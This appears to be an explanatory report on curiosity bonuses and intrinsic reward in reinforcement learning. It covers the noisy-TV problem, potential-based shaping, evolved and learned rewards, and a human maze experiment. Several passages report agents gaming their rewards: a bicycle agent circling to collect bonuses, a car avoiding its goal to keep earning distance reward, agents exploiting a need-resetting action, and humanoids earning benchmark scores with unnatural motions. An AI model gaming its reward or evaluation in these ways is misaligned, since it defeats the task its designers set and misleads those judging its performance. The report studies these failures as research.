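Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, derive a standard from the task reward. They call anything added to that reward a pseudo-reward, and regard it as a correction to the agent's estimate of how good its situation is. The situation includes everything the agent has observed and done so far. An ideal explorer would plan ahead, taking into account that what it learns will change what it does next.

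Their example is a caterpillar on a weed, where each step of eating gives a reward of 21. Moving to a nearby bush gives a reward of −5. The bush has a 10% chance of giving 150 per step, and otherwise it gives nothing. With a discount factor of 0.95, eating the weed forever is worth 21/(1 − 0.95), or 420. Trying the bush first, and coming back if it is empty, is worth about 600.

Many common learning algorithms would keep the caterpillar on the weed. They compare fixed policies, and the policy of going to the bush and staying there, whatever it holds, is worth only 280. A single bonus of 150 for the first bite of the bush would raise that value to about 422, just enough to send the caterpillar there. It would then learn whether to stay. In this case, the bonus makes up for the benefit the algorithm doesn't count, which is finding out what the bush holds.

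Lidayan and colleagues define that benefit as follows:

value of information = value of the agent's position given its whole history − value of the same position given only its initial beliefs

Both values assume that the agent acts as well as possible from then on. Suppose the caterpillar learns, while still on the weed, that the bush is full of food. Its position is now worth 2,845 (−5 + 0.95 × 3,000) instead of 600, so the information is worth 2,245. News that the bush is empty would reduce the value to 420, a loss of 180. Since the bad news is nine times as likely, finding out is worth about 62 on average.

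Now suppose there is a noisy television next to the weed. After the caterpillar watches a thousand pictures, the chance of food in the bush is still 10% and the best plan is still to go and look. The caterpillar's position is worth 600 with or without the pictures, so their value of information is zero. Watching for one step without eating also delays the plan, which is then worth 0.95 × 600, or 570.

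By this standard, some learning is worthless too. If the television repeats a long film, an agent can earn information gain and learning progress by learning to predict it, but the film doesn't help the caterpillar find food. Lidayan and colleagues warn that information gain can distract an agent when its world contains many irrelevant things to learn. By contrast, an empty section of a maze can be well worth exploring, because the agent can then concentrate its search on the rest.

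They define reward hacking as settling on behaviour that maximises the combined reward to the detriment of the task reward. Some agents in the Burda team's maze eventually learned to reach the goal consistently despite the television. They had lost a lot of time, but they would not count as having hacked their reward, because the definition concerns final behaviour. The definition also requires a task. If there is no task reward, no observation can raise it, so an unexplored room and a noisy picture both have zero value of information.

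### Bonuses that cancel

Extra rewards caused problems long before the noisy-TV problem. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and also rewarded it for progress along the way. The agent learned to ride in a loop, collecting the extra reward on every lap.

A remedy followed a year later. The designer gives each state a number called its potential, Φ, which is higher for more promising states. The agent then receives

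bonus = γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

where γ is the discount factor. This is potential-based shaping. Suppose that three states, A, B and C, form a loop, that their potentials are 0, 2 and 5, and that γ is 0.9. One lap brings these bonuses:

- A to B: 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8
- B to C: 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5
- C to A: 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5

With later rewards discounted as usual, the total is

1.8 + 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.9² × (−5) = 1.8 + 2.25 − 4.05 = 0

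The agent gains no net reward by completing a lap. If it had received only the two positive bonuses, as in the bicycle example, every lap would have increased its total reward.

The same cancellation happens on any route. Each potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so over an endless run only the potential of the starting state remains, with a minus sign. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). They also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other form of bonus might make a worse policy look best.

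Wiewiora (2011) showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a designer can replace such a bonus by adding the potentials to the agent's initial estimates of how much reward each action will bring. Given the same experiences, an agent with the bonus and an agent with the adjusted estimates update their estimates by the same amounts, and they behave identically under almost all common rules for choosing actions. The bonus therefore adds little to what an agent pursues, because it is equivalent to an initial guess that experience can correct.

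### Potentials that depend on the past

A curiosity reward usually depends on what the agent has already seen, so a potential for each state can't express it. Lidayan and colleagues therefore assign potentials to histories:

bonus = γ × φ(history now) − φ(history one step ago)

But when an agent returns to A after a lap, its history is longer than before. The longer history may have a higher potential, so the agent's bonuses may not cancel.

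Lidayan's team prove two results. In meta-learning, where a system searches for a good learning algorithm, bonuses of this form never change which algorithm is best, and no other form can guarantee this. The second result covers an ordinary agent that learns a single policy, and it also requires that the potential never fall and that it have an upper limit. Such a potential eventually almost stops rising, after which the bonus can hardly favour one policy over another. From some point on, the policy with the highest combined return is nearly the best for the task. The proof doesn't show how long this takes. It also assumes that all episodes have the same length, although a designer can work around this by giving the remaining bonuses when an episode ends early.

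In one test, an agent could pull any of 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. The potential was the number of different levers tried so far, and γ was 0.9. After 40 levers, pulling a new one brings a bonus of 0.9 × 41 − 40, or −3.1, while pulling a familiar one brings −4. The new lever's bonus is 0.9 higher, but the higher potential lowers every later bonus by 0.1. Discounted, these losses add up to 0.9 and cancel the gain. Once the agent has tried all 100 levers, every pull brings a bonus of −10, so only the task reward distinguishes them.

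The agent tried more levers than an agent without a bonus and settled on the right lever. Another agent received a bonus for variety in its last ten pulls. It kept switching between the right lever and the others, which gave it more combined reward but less task reward.

The choice of potential also affects whether the bonus helps. In *MountainCar*, Lidayan and colleagues first rewarded the car for its distance from the bottom of the valley. The car got further up the slopes early in training, but then learned to avoid the goal to keep collecting the bonus. Using the same distance as a potential prevented this but didn't speed up learning, perhaps because the car lost reward whenever it rolled back to gather speed. When the potential was the greatest distance reached so far, the car learned to reach the goal sooner and kept doing so.

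A prediction-error bonus can't serve directly as such a potential, because the error rises when the agent looks at a television and falls when it looks away. The team therefore replaced the bonus of Pathak's team with two parts:

1. To reward unfamiliar states, each state has a potential equal to the error of a fixed model, much as in random network distillation.
2. To reward learning, each history has a potential based on the best accuracy that the world model has reached so far on a fixed set of transitions.

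Watching noise can't raise the accuracy without limit. Forgetting and relearning can't bring unlimited reward either, because the second potential never falls and has a maximum. The designer can occasionally update the fixed model and the test transitions, as long as the model doesn't change during an episode and the transitions stay the same for long enough.

The researchers tried this in a row of eight states with a reward at the far end. In two states near the start, the action "watch TV" moved the agent to one of those two states at random. When watching earned an average of at least 1 per step from the original bonus, the agent reliably learned to watch and earned almost no task reward. With the converted bonus, the agent found the reward sooner than an agent without any bonus and kept returning to it.

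This was an easy test for the first part of the bonus. The researchers wrote that part's fixed model by hand, with no error in the starting state, an error of 1 in the next three and 3 in the last four, so the potential rose toward the reward. However, the accuracy part also helped when they used it alone.

### A means or a rival

These results suggest a dilemma for anyone who thinks that a curiosity reward gives a machine a goal of its own. If the bonus is guaranteed not to change the best policy, curiosity is only a means. It may help the agent find that policy sooner, but an agent that finds it does what the task alone would have required. If the bonus keeps its own weight, it can draw the agent away from the task. Suppose an agent can earn a task reward of 1 every 20 steps, or watch the one-pixel television for a bonus of 0.25 per step. The task is worth 0.05 per step, so watching the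 television earns more reward once the weight on the bonus exceeds 0.2.

Curiosity can compete with the task reward even without noise. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, found that random network distillation greatly improved scores in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but in *James Bond* an agent did much better with the task reward alone. They suggest that when points are easy to find, unexplored places distract the agent from collecting them. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) reports a similar effect in agents that combine vision and language. A weight of 0.1 to 0.3 on the curiosity reward worked best, while 0.5 distracted the agents from their tasks.

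Chen's team adjusts the weight on curiosity according to task performance. They train one policy on the task reward alone and another on the task reward plus a curiosity bonus. If the curious policy earns less task reward, they give the task reward more weight. Their method matched the better of the two alternatives in both games, and they report consistent gains across 61 Atari games. This makes curiosity a means again, since the bonus keeps its influence only while the task score doesn't suffer.

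Bonuses that fade with time seem to avoid the dilemma. In a world without noise, a count-based or prediction-error bonus may compete with the task early on, but eventually it has almost no effect on which policy is best. By contrast, *CIM* (2022) warns that one bonus that doesn't fade, which rewards an agent for spreading its time over many states, permanently biases the final policy.

A designer can also force a bonus to fade. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with random network distillation in *Montezuma's Revenge*, steadily reducing the bonus to zero by halfway through training. The agent did well at first, but its score fell rapidly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered, apparently because the agent still needed the bonus. A fading bonus therefore moves from one side of the dilemma to the other, and if it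 fades too soon, it stops being a useful means.

Two methods with a stronger guarantee did no better. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), Forbes, Gupta and colleagues let the agent collect curiosity rewards throughout an episode and subtracted them all at the end. This had worked in small grid worlds, but in *Montezuma's Revenge* the agent never scored. Because the agent discounts later rewards, the final deduction has to grow with the length of the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, the deduction after 1,000 steps would be about 23,000 times the discounted total of the bonuses. The method in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) can instead subtract each bonus after a fixed delay. A delay of one step worked best, but the agent still scored less than with the ordinary bonus.

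The 2025 team's own method separately estimates how much task reward and how much curiosity reward each action will bring. It changes the bonus only where the bonus would reverse how an action rates on task reward alone. In the most successful version, these corrections start at zero and reach full strength by the end of training, because the early estimates are poor. Over 20 runs, this version scored significantly higher than the ordinary bonus.

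This shows that a bonus can last throughout training and make a difference without outweighing the task reward. But it doesn't make curiosity an independent standard for behavior. In the ideal form of the method, the bonus can't even break a tie between two actions that are equally good for the task.

### Games without a score

The dilemma no longer applies when an agent has no task reward, because there is then no such reward for curiosity to support or outweigh. Burda and colleagues trained such agents on a prediction-error bonus alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a juggling task and a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. The researchers recorded the game scores but didn't use them in training.

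They also withheld the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal what the task is. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, an agent can get a high score when its only reward is 1 for every step it stays alive. For the curious agents, losing a life was just another event, but they still learned to avoid it because it sent them back to the beginning of the game, which they could already predict.

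Curious agents outscored an agent acting at random in 75% of the Atari games when they used the features that Pathak's team had introduced, and in 70% when they used random features. Beating random play is a weak test, but in some games the scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the score itself. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. The robot learned something like walking.

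In *Breakout*, curiosity can produce points. Every brick the ball hits disappears and adds to the score. As bricks disappear, the remaining pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict, so an agent looking for surprises keeps hitting them. As a general explanation, Burda's team suggest that game designers arrange new things along the path to success to guide human players. The match between curiosity and score may therefore reflect the designers' work.

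The match did not hold in every game. In some, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, a curious agent could do worse than random play. The researchers attribute such failures either to poor exploration or to scores that have little to do with exploring. In *Pong*, the agent's games grew longer while its score levelled off, because it had learned to keep the ball bouncing instead of winning points. Judged by score, this looks like a failure, although the long rallies presumably earned the agent plenty of curiosity reward.

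In another version of *Pong*, curiosity controlled both paddles, so the score didn't show how well the agent played. Burda's team measured the length of the games instead, and the rallies eventually became so long that the emulator malfunctioned. For juggling, they counted bounces. They acknowledge that a game's score is "just a proxy for pure exploration", but in most of the games they still used it to judge agents that had never received it as a reward.

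Later researchers have tried other standards. *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (2020) compares agents with human players in four environments. The variety of an agent's observations correlated at 0.89 with how closely it behaved like people, but at only 0.54 with task reward. For information gain, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.49. But random static also makes observations more varied, so variety would be a misleading measure in a room with a noisy television. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, let agents explore without a task and then test how well what they have learned transfers to later tasks, so their standard still depends on tasks.

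Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, propose a standard that needs no task reward. They compare policies by how well the experience gathered under one could substitute for the experience that others would have provided. In a single simple environment, they show that policies can maximise a count-based, prediction-error or information-gain reward even though another policy would have been at least as informative in every respect and more informative in some. By this standard, an agent with no task can still fail at exploring, but the researchers chose the standard, and the agent's own reward does not include it.

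## In what sense is a curiosity reward intrinsic, and who writes it?

Calling a reward "intrinsic" can mean that the machine calculates it internally, that it depends on what the agent knows, that the agent pursues it for its own sake, or that it originates with the agent. The bonus that keeps an agent in front of a noisy television is intrinsic in only the first three senses.

### Calculated inside the machine

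In *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Barto and Şimşek (2005) warn against taking the agent in a reinforcement learning diagram for a whole animal or robot. The agent is only the part that learns from reward, and everything else counts as its environment, including most of an animal's own brain. These diagrams usually show the reward coming from the environment, which makes every reward look external, even one produced inside the animal or robot.

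Barto and Şimşek therefore divide the environment into an external part, which is the world outside the body, and an internal part. The internal part contains bodily conditions such as blood sugar and temperature, along with memories, knowledge and the mechanism that calculates rewards. A pat on the head comes from outside, but it works as a reward only because something in the brain turns it into a reward signal. They conclude that, on this view, all reward is intrinsic.

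The television bonus fits the picture. The pixel's colour reaches the agent from outside, but programs inside the machine produce the forecast, the comparison and the resulting 0.25. A task reward could also be calculated inside the machine. A video game's program normally keeps the score, but a designer could have the agent's own software work it out from the screen. The agent would receive the same rewards and learn the same policy, so where a reward is calculated doesn't distinguish curiosity from a task reward.

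Asking what triggers a reward doesn't settle whether it is intrinsic either. Barto, Singh and Lewis point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that the reward from food depends on both an external object and how full the animal is, while a curiosity reward depends on both external events and the agent's ability to predict them. If someone unplugs the television, the agent soon learns to predict the blank screen and the bonus stops, although nobody has touched the agent.

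Barto and Şimşek therefore replace the distinction between inside and outside with one between problem-specific and problem-independent rewards. An extrinsic reward comes from a function written for a particular problem, such as playing backgammon or dispatching lifts. An intrinsic reward comes from a function designed to help an agent learn to solve a wide class of problems. A prediction-error bonus is intrinsic in this sense, since Burda and colleagues used one in 54 environments.

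But this kind of independence comes in degrees. The agent in the simulated playroom earned its bonus only for unexpected changes in light and sound, because its designers had decided those changes mattered. The same bonus would be useless in a silent world with constant light. The distinction also depends on what a designer made the function for, so it can't show that the reward is the agent's own.

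### Dependent on what the agent knows

The roboticists Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frederic Kaplan define intrinsic motivation without mentioning a designer. According to *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, they consider an activity intrinsically motivating if its interest "depends primarily on the collation or comparison of information from different stimuli", regardless of what those stimuli mean.

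The television bonus meets this definition because it compares a forecast with an observation. Suppose the pixel turns white, which counts as 1. The bonus is 0.01 if the agent forecast 0.9, 0.25 if it forecast 0.5, and 0.81 if it forecast 0.1. Whether the pixel belongs to a map or to random noise makes no difference. By contrast, a point for reaching a goal is worth the same whether or not the agent expected to reach it.

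Hunger complicates this contrast because it also makes an outcome's value depend on the animal's internal state. Barto separates the "informational" side of the internal environment, which includes memories and beliefs, from its "vegetative" side, which includes hunger. Novelty and surprise depend on the informational side.

The definition also covers rewards that discourage exploring. A bonus for every correct forecast, for example, also compares an expectation with an observation, but an agent could earn it by sitting in a dark room, where forecasting is easy. Dependence on the agent's knowledge therefore does distinguish curiosity rewards from points, but a reward can depend on knowledge without having anything to do with curiosity.

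### Pursued for its own sake

Psychologists distinguish primary rewards, which work without prior learning, from secondary rewards, which work because an animal has learned to associate them with primary ones. In reinforcement learning, the reward function supplies the primary rewards, and the agent's learned estimates of future reward act as secondary rewards. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues count curiosity rewards as primary.

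If the agent at the television, for example, watched only because screens had led to points in the past, it would stop watching once they no longer did. An agent with a prediction-error bonus keeps watching even if it has never received a point. Its learned estimates may draw it towards the room with the screen, but it doesn't collect the bonus in order to get anything else.

This describes only how the agent behaves. Barto and Şimşek write that a motivated agent must "want" to bring about an event, and that this must show in its behaviour. A reward that trains a skill without affecting what the agent chooses to do wouldn't count. The television bonus passes this test. But Ryan and Deci's definition refers to "inherent satisfactions", and Barto notes that the standard theory of reinforcement learning does not cover whether a reward feels pleasant, so persistent watching is not evidence that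 the agent enjoys it.

Game points are also primary rewards. An agent trained on a game's score pursues the score for its own sake in the same behavioural sense, even though the score is the standard example of an extrinsic reward.

### Originating with the agent

The agent at the television can change its predictions and its policy, but not the rule a designer chose for turning its prediction errors into reward. If the designer had made errors lower the reward instead of raising it, the same learning algorithm would have led the agent away from the television and into the dark room.

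Barto and Şimşek note that a reinforcement learning system appears to be extrinsically motivated, since someone supplies the reward function as part of the learning problem. They answer by dividing the environment into internal and external parts. This division explains where the machine calculates the reward, but not who decided what to calculate.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) draw a distinction closer to this question in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They call a goal subjective if the agent that maximises the reward also holds the preferences behind it, and objective if a designer holds them. They work out which conditions preferences must meet for a reward function to express them. One condition is that the preferences aren't circular, as they would be if someone preferred apples to bananas, bananas to chocolate and chocolate to apples. They first prove the result for an agent's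 own preferences and then extend it to a designer's. The same reward function could therefore express either, so you can't tell from its formula whose preferences it expresses.

| Sense of "intrinsic" | Bonus for watching the television | Points for reaching a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated inside the machine | Yes | If the designer puts the calculation there |
| Dependent on what the agent knows | Yes | No |
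| Pursued for its own sake | Yes, judging by behaviour | Yes, judging by behaviour |
| Originating with the agent | No | No |

So a reward can come from inside a machine, depend on what the machine knows, and drive its behaviour by itself, even though someone else chose it.

### Choosing a reward by its results

Animals didn't choose their curiosity either. Presumably it evolved because curious animals left more descendants. Singh and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure for choosing reward functions, which they call the optimal reward framework:

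r* = arg max over r of 𝔼(E ~ P) 𝔼(h ~ ⟨A(r), E⟩) [ F(h) ]

Here r is a candidate reward function, and A(r) is an agent that learns from it. E is an environment drawn from a distribution P of possible environments, and h is the history of the agent's whole life there. The fitness function F scores that life, for example by the number of meals eaten, and 𝔼 stands for an average. The best reward function, r*, is the one whose agents have the highest average fitness across many environments.

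The agent spends its life learning to get more of r, while a separate search maximises fitness by comparing whole lives under different versions of r. One version rewards the agent directly for whatever raises its fitness. Because the search includes this version, the winner can't do worse on average, but it may do better if the agent is too short-lived or limited to find the fittest behaviour by itself. Singh and colleagues cite a similar argument by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels. An agent that fully understood the world would do best if it valued only the number of its descendants, but without that understanding it can do better if it also values eating and sex.

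### Boxes that are empty at first

In their first experiment, an agent lived on a 6-by-6 grid with boxes in two of the four corners. Every closed box contained food, which escaped unless the agent ate it on the step after opening the box. An open box closed again with a probability of 10% per step. Each meal added 1 to the agent's fitness. The positions of the boxes stayed the same throughout a life but differed between lives.

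Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent had just eaten and whether each box was open, half-open or closed. When food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps, the best-performing function gave 0.7 for eating while the other box was open and 0.3 for eating while it was closed. It also gave a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 for having just opened a box, and small penalties in all other situations. It therefore rewarded playing with boxes, although opening a box adds nothing to fitness.

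A harder version doubled the agent's life to 20,000 steps and left the boxes empty for the first half. An agent rewarded only for eating gained nothing by opening them during that time. Under the winning reward function, a hungry agent usually lost 0.05 per step but only 0.01 when it had just opened a box. This small difference was enough to make it practise finding and opening the boxes, so it was ready when the food appeared.

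The winning agents also learned to run back and forth between the boxes and eat from both, while agents with the best reward based only on eating mostly waited beside one box. Some other reward functions made agents keep both boxes open even more often, but these agents didn't take the time to eat. Keeping the boxes open had become a degenerate optimum, and the search rejected these reward functions because it scored them by how often the agents ate.

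### Looking for the next worm

The second experiment produced a reward much closer to the curiosity rewards in this report. A simulated bird lived on a 3-by-3 grid with three dead-end corridors, one of which had a worm at its end. The bird couldn't see the worm until it got there. After each meal, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors.

The bird planned its moves with a model of its world, but the model assumed that the bird could see everything relevant. It therefore kept predicting food in places where the bird had eaten before. To see whether a suitable reward could make up for this, Singh and colleagues searched for the best weights in

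reward = a × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. An action repeated immediately earns nothing from the second term, and one that the bird last took 100 steps ago earns 0.99 × b.

| Reward | Weight on eating (a) | Weight on actions not taken recently (b) | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
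|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best combination found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating got stuck and ate about one worm in its life, far fewer than a bird that moved at random. The bird that ate the most was rewarded for both novelty and eating, with novelty weighted nearly seven times as heavily.

This result softens the dilemma over whether curiosity is a means to another goal or a rival to it. A potential-based bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, but the bird could not find that policy because its model was faulty. The bonus so had to change what the bird pursued, and it had to last because each new worm was somewhere else. The bird still sought novelty only because this served a fitness function that Singh and colleagues had chosen.

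### A difference of degree

Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no sharp distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic reward. The same search produces both, and they differ in how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to fitness. In the experiment with the boxes, eating contributes immediately, while opening boxes contributes only through what the agent learns. In nature, sex is more closely connected to evolutionary success than childhood play is, but neither is that success itself. Singh and colleagues add that, strictly speaking, all primary rewards could therefore count as intrinsic.

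The experiments show convincingly that one search can produce both kinds of reward, but they don't rule out differences other than directness. The bird's novelty bonus, for example, depends on the bird's own history in a way that the reward for a meal does not. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that typical intrinsic rewards often depend on the agent's internal state. They argue that the outside world varies from one life to the next but every agent has a memory, so a search for generally useful rewards will tend to find some that use it. They don't define intrinsic reward by this dependence, and the rewards for opening boxes support their position, because those rewards did not depend on what the agent knew.

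### Evolved and learned rewards

Testing every candidate reward function works only when there are few of them. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) instead used genetic programming, which varies and selects small computer programs over many generations. The programs were reward functions for an agent that had to find food and water in a grid and couldn't eat while thirsty. Agents with the evolved reward functions ate more than agents with the best one from an earlier exhaustive search. Adding irrelevant random numbers to the programs' inputs slowed evolution only a little.

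A faster approach is to calculate how a small change in the reward would affect the agent's results. In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) gave an agent two neural networks, one that chose actions and one that produced an additional reward. Training repeated these steps:

1. The agent plays and collects both the game's points and the additional reward.
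2. The policy changes in the direction that raises the sum of the two.
3. The method estimates how a different additional reward would have changed the policy, and how that would have affected the points.
4. The reward network changes in the direction that leads to more points.

The learned reward improved results in all 15 Atari games tested, by more than 10% in nine of them. The researchers chose the best settings for each game, which favours the learned reward somewhat. It also helped on four of five tasks with simulated robots that received their task reward only every 20 steps, but hurt on the fifth.

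They also trained robots on the learned reward alone. On three of the five tasks, these policies did about as well as policies trained on both the learned reward and the task reward, so the reward network had learned enough about those tasks to replace the task reward. This shows how loosely researchers use the word "intrinsic". At any given moment, the network gave the same reward for the same observation and action, whatever the agent expected to happen, which makes it more a learned substitute for the task reward than a curiosity reward.

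Something closer to curiosity appeared in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020), which gave the reward network a memory of the agent's whole life. Each life consisted of many episodes and started with an untrained policy. The reward network carried over from one life to the next, and training adjusted it to increase the task reward collected over a whole life.

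In one set of lives, the agent explored empty rooms with an invisible goal that stayed in the same place for all 200 episodes. The network learned to reward the agent for going to unvisited places until it found the goal, and then for returning there. A count-based bonus and the bonus of Pathak's team kept encouraging exploration after the agent had found the goal. The learned reward stopped doing so because each life used to train it had only one goal to find.

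In another test, the agent could collect three objects, A, B and C. A's value ranged from −1 to 1, B was worth 0 or less, and C was worth 0 or more. The learned reward led new agents to avoid B, try both A and C, and then stay with the better one. When the researchers swapped the values of A and C every 250 episodes, the network began to penalise the object the agent currently preferred a few episodes before the swap, which made it easier for the agent to switch in time.

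No one wrote a formula for novelty in these experiments. Curiosity appeared because it helped, and stopped when it no longer did. But the worlds were small grids, and an agent with an untrained policy still had to learn everything else from scratch. A competing method that carried over a ready-made policy did better in the same worlds. When the researchers reversed the directions of the agent's movements, that method did poorly, while the learned reward still worked.

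### When a person sets only the outer objective

Zheng's experiments make it less clear what it means for a reward to come from outside the agent. No person wrote the formula for these rewards, but an agent that starts life with a reward network shaped by other agents' lifetimes still didn't produce the reward itself. The 2018 method is a harder case because the reward changes in response to the agent's own experience during its only lifetime. But every change is meant to raise the game's score, which the agent had no part in choosing.

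People also influence a learned reward by choosing the training environments, even if they never specify what the agent should be curious about. In the empty rooms, the reward stopped encouraging exploration once the agent found the goal. If the researchers had hidden several goals, the network would presumably have learned to keep encouraging exploration after the agent found the first one.

A recent search shows the effect of leaving something out of the chosen environments. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) gave agents four artificial needs, which they could satisfy by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, or operating a door or box. A search over more than a thousand training runs set how much each need mattered, how far each event satisfied it, and how fast the need returned. The main search method selected a reward in which only the need for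 new views returned during an episode, which gave agents a lasting appetite for novelty.

This reward also helped on a task not used in the search, where it beat the task reward alone, a standard novelty bonus and the best reward from a random search. But only 4 of 20 agents solved the task reliably, compared with all 20 when a person had tied the needs to the right key and door.

Metoyer then added an action that set all the needs to zero and rewarded the agent as if it had satisfied them. On one of the original tasks, agents' average success rate over training fell from 83% without this action to 14% with it, which was worse than with no additional reward. The search had selected the reward based only on its results in worlds without this action. A search in a world without televisions would likewise have no basis for rejecting a reward for noise.

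Language models now write reward functions too. In the systems that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares, a model reads a task description, writes several reward functions as code, receives reports on the agents trained with them and revises the code. In one round of a button-pressing task, eight functions produced agents with success rates from 0% to 89%. These are task rewards rather than curiosity rewards, but they show how much of the reward writing people can hand over to a model. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) also trains the model that proposes the rewards, based on how well the resulting agents perform.

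People still supply the score at the end, and agents can exploit that too. The 2026 comparison included simulated humanoid robots that had to walk or crawl. Nine of 67 trained agents earned more than three quarters of the available score, and the human raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally. The researchers then wrote simple programs that earned similar scores by hopping backwards or rocking in place. The flaw was therefore in the benchmark's own score, and a better search for reward functions would only have found more ways to raise it.

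### Does an evolved reward make an agent?

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) trace the rewards of artificial agents, including curiosity rewards borrowed from psychology, to engineers' decisions. They accept that evolution can explain where an animal's rewards come from, but deny that an evolutionary source is enough to account for agency. This casts doubt on the idea that a reward would belong to the agent itself if it came from a process like natural evolution, whose outer objective nobody set.

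Hamidi and Deacon argue that evolution can't start until something maintains and copies itself. Selection can explain why some organisms have better rewards than others, but not how organisms with anything at stake arose in the first place. They look for the answer in thermodynamics, the physics of energy and disorder. A living thing has to keep taking in energy and material to hold itself together, or it dies. They argue that any formal account of agency has to begin with this activity, because an organism's more abstract goals ultimately serve it.

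The worm experiment illustrates how a simulated agent can survive without meeting its needs. The bird that ate about one worm lived for 10,000 steps, as long as the birds that ate more than 400. The program labelled it "hungry" nearly all the time, but hunger did it no harm. Metoyer's agents could satisfy all their needs by pressing a button that changed four numbers, whereas an animal that switched off its hunger without eating would starve. An agent watching a noisy television can likewise watch forever, because its continued existence does not depend on what it does.

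Hamidi and Deacon consider such self-maintenance necessary for agency but not sufficient for the kind that people have. Even its necessity is open to doubt. An engineer could build a robot that has to find its own electricity and repair its own parts, and still write its curiosity reward by hand. The robot would have something to lose from watching television all day, but its interest in the screen would still come from the formula the engineer wrote.

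Hamidi and Deacon also describe how rewards might arise within a single life. On one hypothesis about the brain, patterns of neural activity copy themselves, vary and compete, much as organisms do, and some of these patterns could act as reward functions. A reward that emerged this way would more plausibly originate with the individual than one inherited from ancestors or supplied by a designer. They concede that these mechanisms are still hypothetical.

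## Are people drawn to noise in the same way?

Random pictures can hold people's attention too, at least when people can call up new ones themselves. In a 2025 experiment, participants kept going back to a part of a maze that showed pictures in random order, and some did so when they had nothing left to gain. Their choices looked more like those of an agent with a novelty bonus than those of an agent rewarded for prediction errors. In other experiments, where people could see how well they were learning, some moved on from what they couldn't learn.

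### Fifty pictures that lead nowhere

The maze comes from *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Each participant saw a picture with three grey disks below it, and clicking a disk brought up another picture. There were 61 pictures, or states. Three were goals, six formed a path towards them, and two were traps from which people had to start the path again. The other 50 made up a random region. Partway along the path, one disk led to a random picture from this region. From each picture in the region, two disks led to another random picture, and the third always led back to the path.

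The participants knew that the three goals were worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and that they had to reach any of them five times, earning its value each time. They didn't know the layout, or whether the maze contained any randomness. The last disk on the path almost always led to the same goal, with about a one in a hundred million chance of leading to one of the other two. So everyone found the same goal, but the researchers randomly varied its value between participants. Of the 57 participants in the analysis, 21 found a goal worth 2 francs, 19 found one worth 3 and 17 found one worth 4.

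This value determined how much more people could earn by searching. Someone who had found the 2-franc goal could earn up to 8 francs more by reaching the 4-franc goal in each of the four remaining rounds, while someone who had found the 4-franc goal could earn nothing more by searching.

People whose first goal was worth less searched longer in later rounds and spent a larger share of their time in the random region (both correlations were about −0.5). In the 2-franc group, searches did not get shorter between the second round and the fifth. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept visiting the random region even after finding the top prize.

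Modirshanechi and colleagues think it was rational for the 2-franc group to keep searching, since its members knew that better goals existed. They criticize the group for spending too much of the search in the random region, where an ideal information-seeker would have spent less and less time. The analysis may understate how much people explored without a reason, because it leaves out two participants who didn't finish and four who took more than three times as many steps as their group's average. The researchers took the high step counts as a sign of inattention, but three of those four participants had found the 4-franc goal.

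The result appears to contradict a long-standing belief that people are immune to the noisy-TV problem. But the researchers point out that their participants were choosing to bring up new pictures rather than passively watching a flickering screen. In that respect, they were much like the agent with a remote control in Burda and colleagues' maze.

### Did the participants know their way around?

People might have kept entering the random region because they were lost. To check, the researchers gave participants a sheet of scattered pictures after the last round and asked them to draw the connections between them. The sheet showed the path, the traps, one picture from the random region and one that had never appeared in the maze. Each person's score was the share of the 13 real connections they drew minus the share of the 24 false ones. Random drawing would score 0 on average, and a perfect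 map would score 1.

The average was about 0.56 in the 2-franc group, 0.51 in the 3-franc group and 0.44 in the 4-franc group, so the people who explored most had, if anything, the best maps. Thirty of the 57 participants drew the whole path from the traps to the last picture before the goal. About 28% connected the path to the picture from the random region, but nobody connected that point on the path to the picture they had never seen. Half of those who drew the connection to the random region had never made that move, so they had apparently worked out that any picture from the region could appear there.

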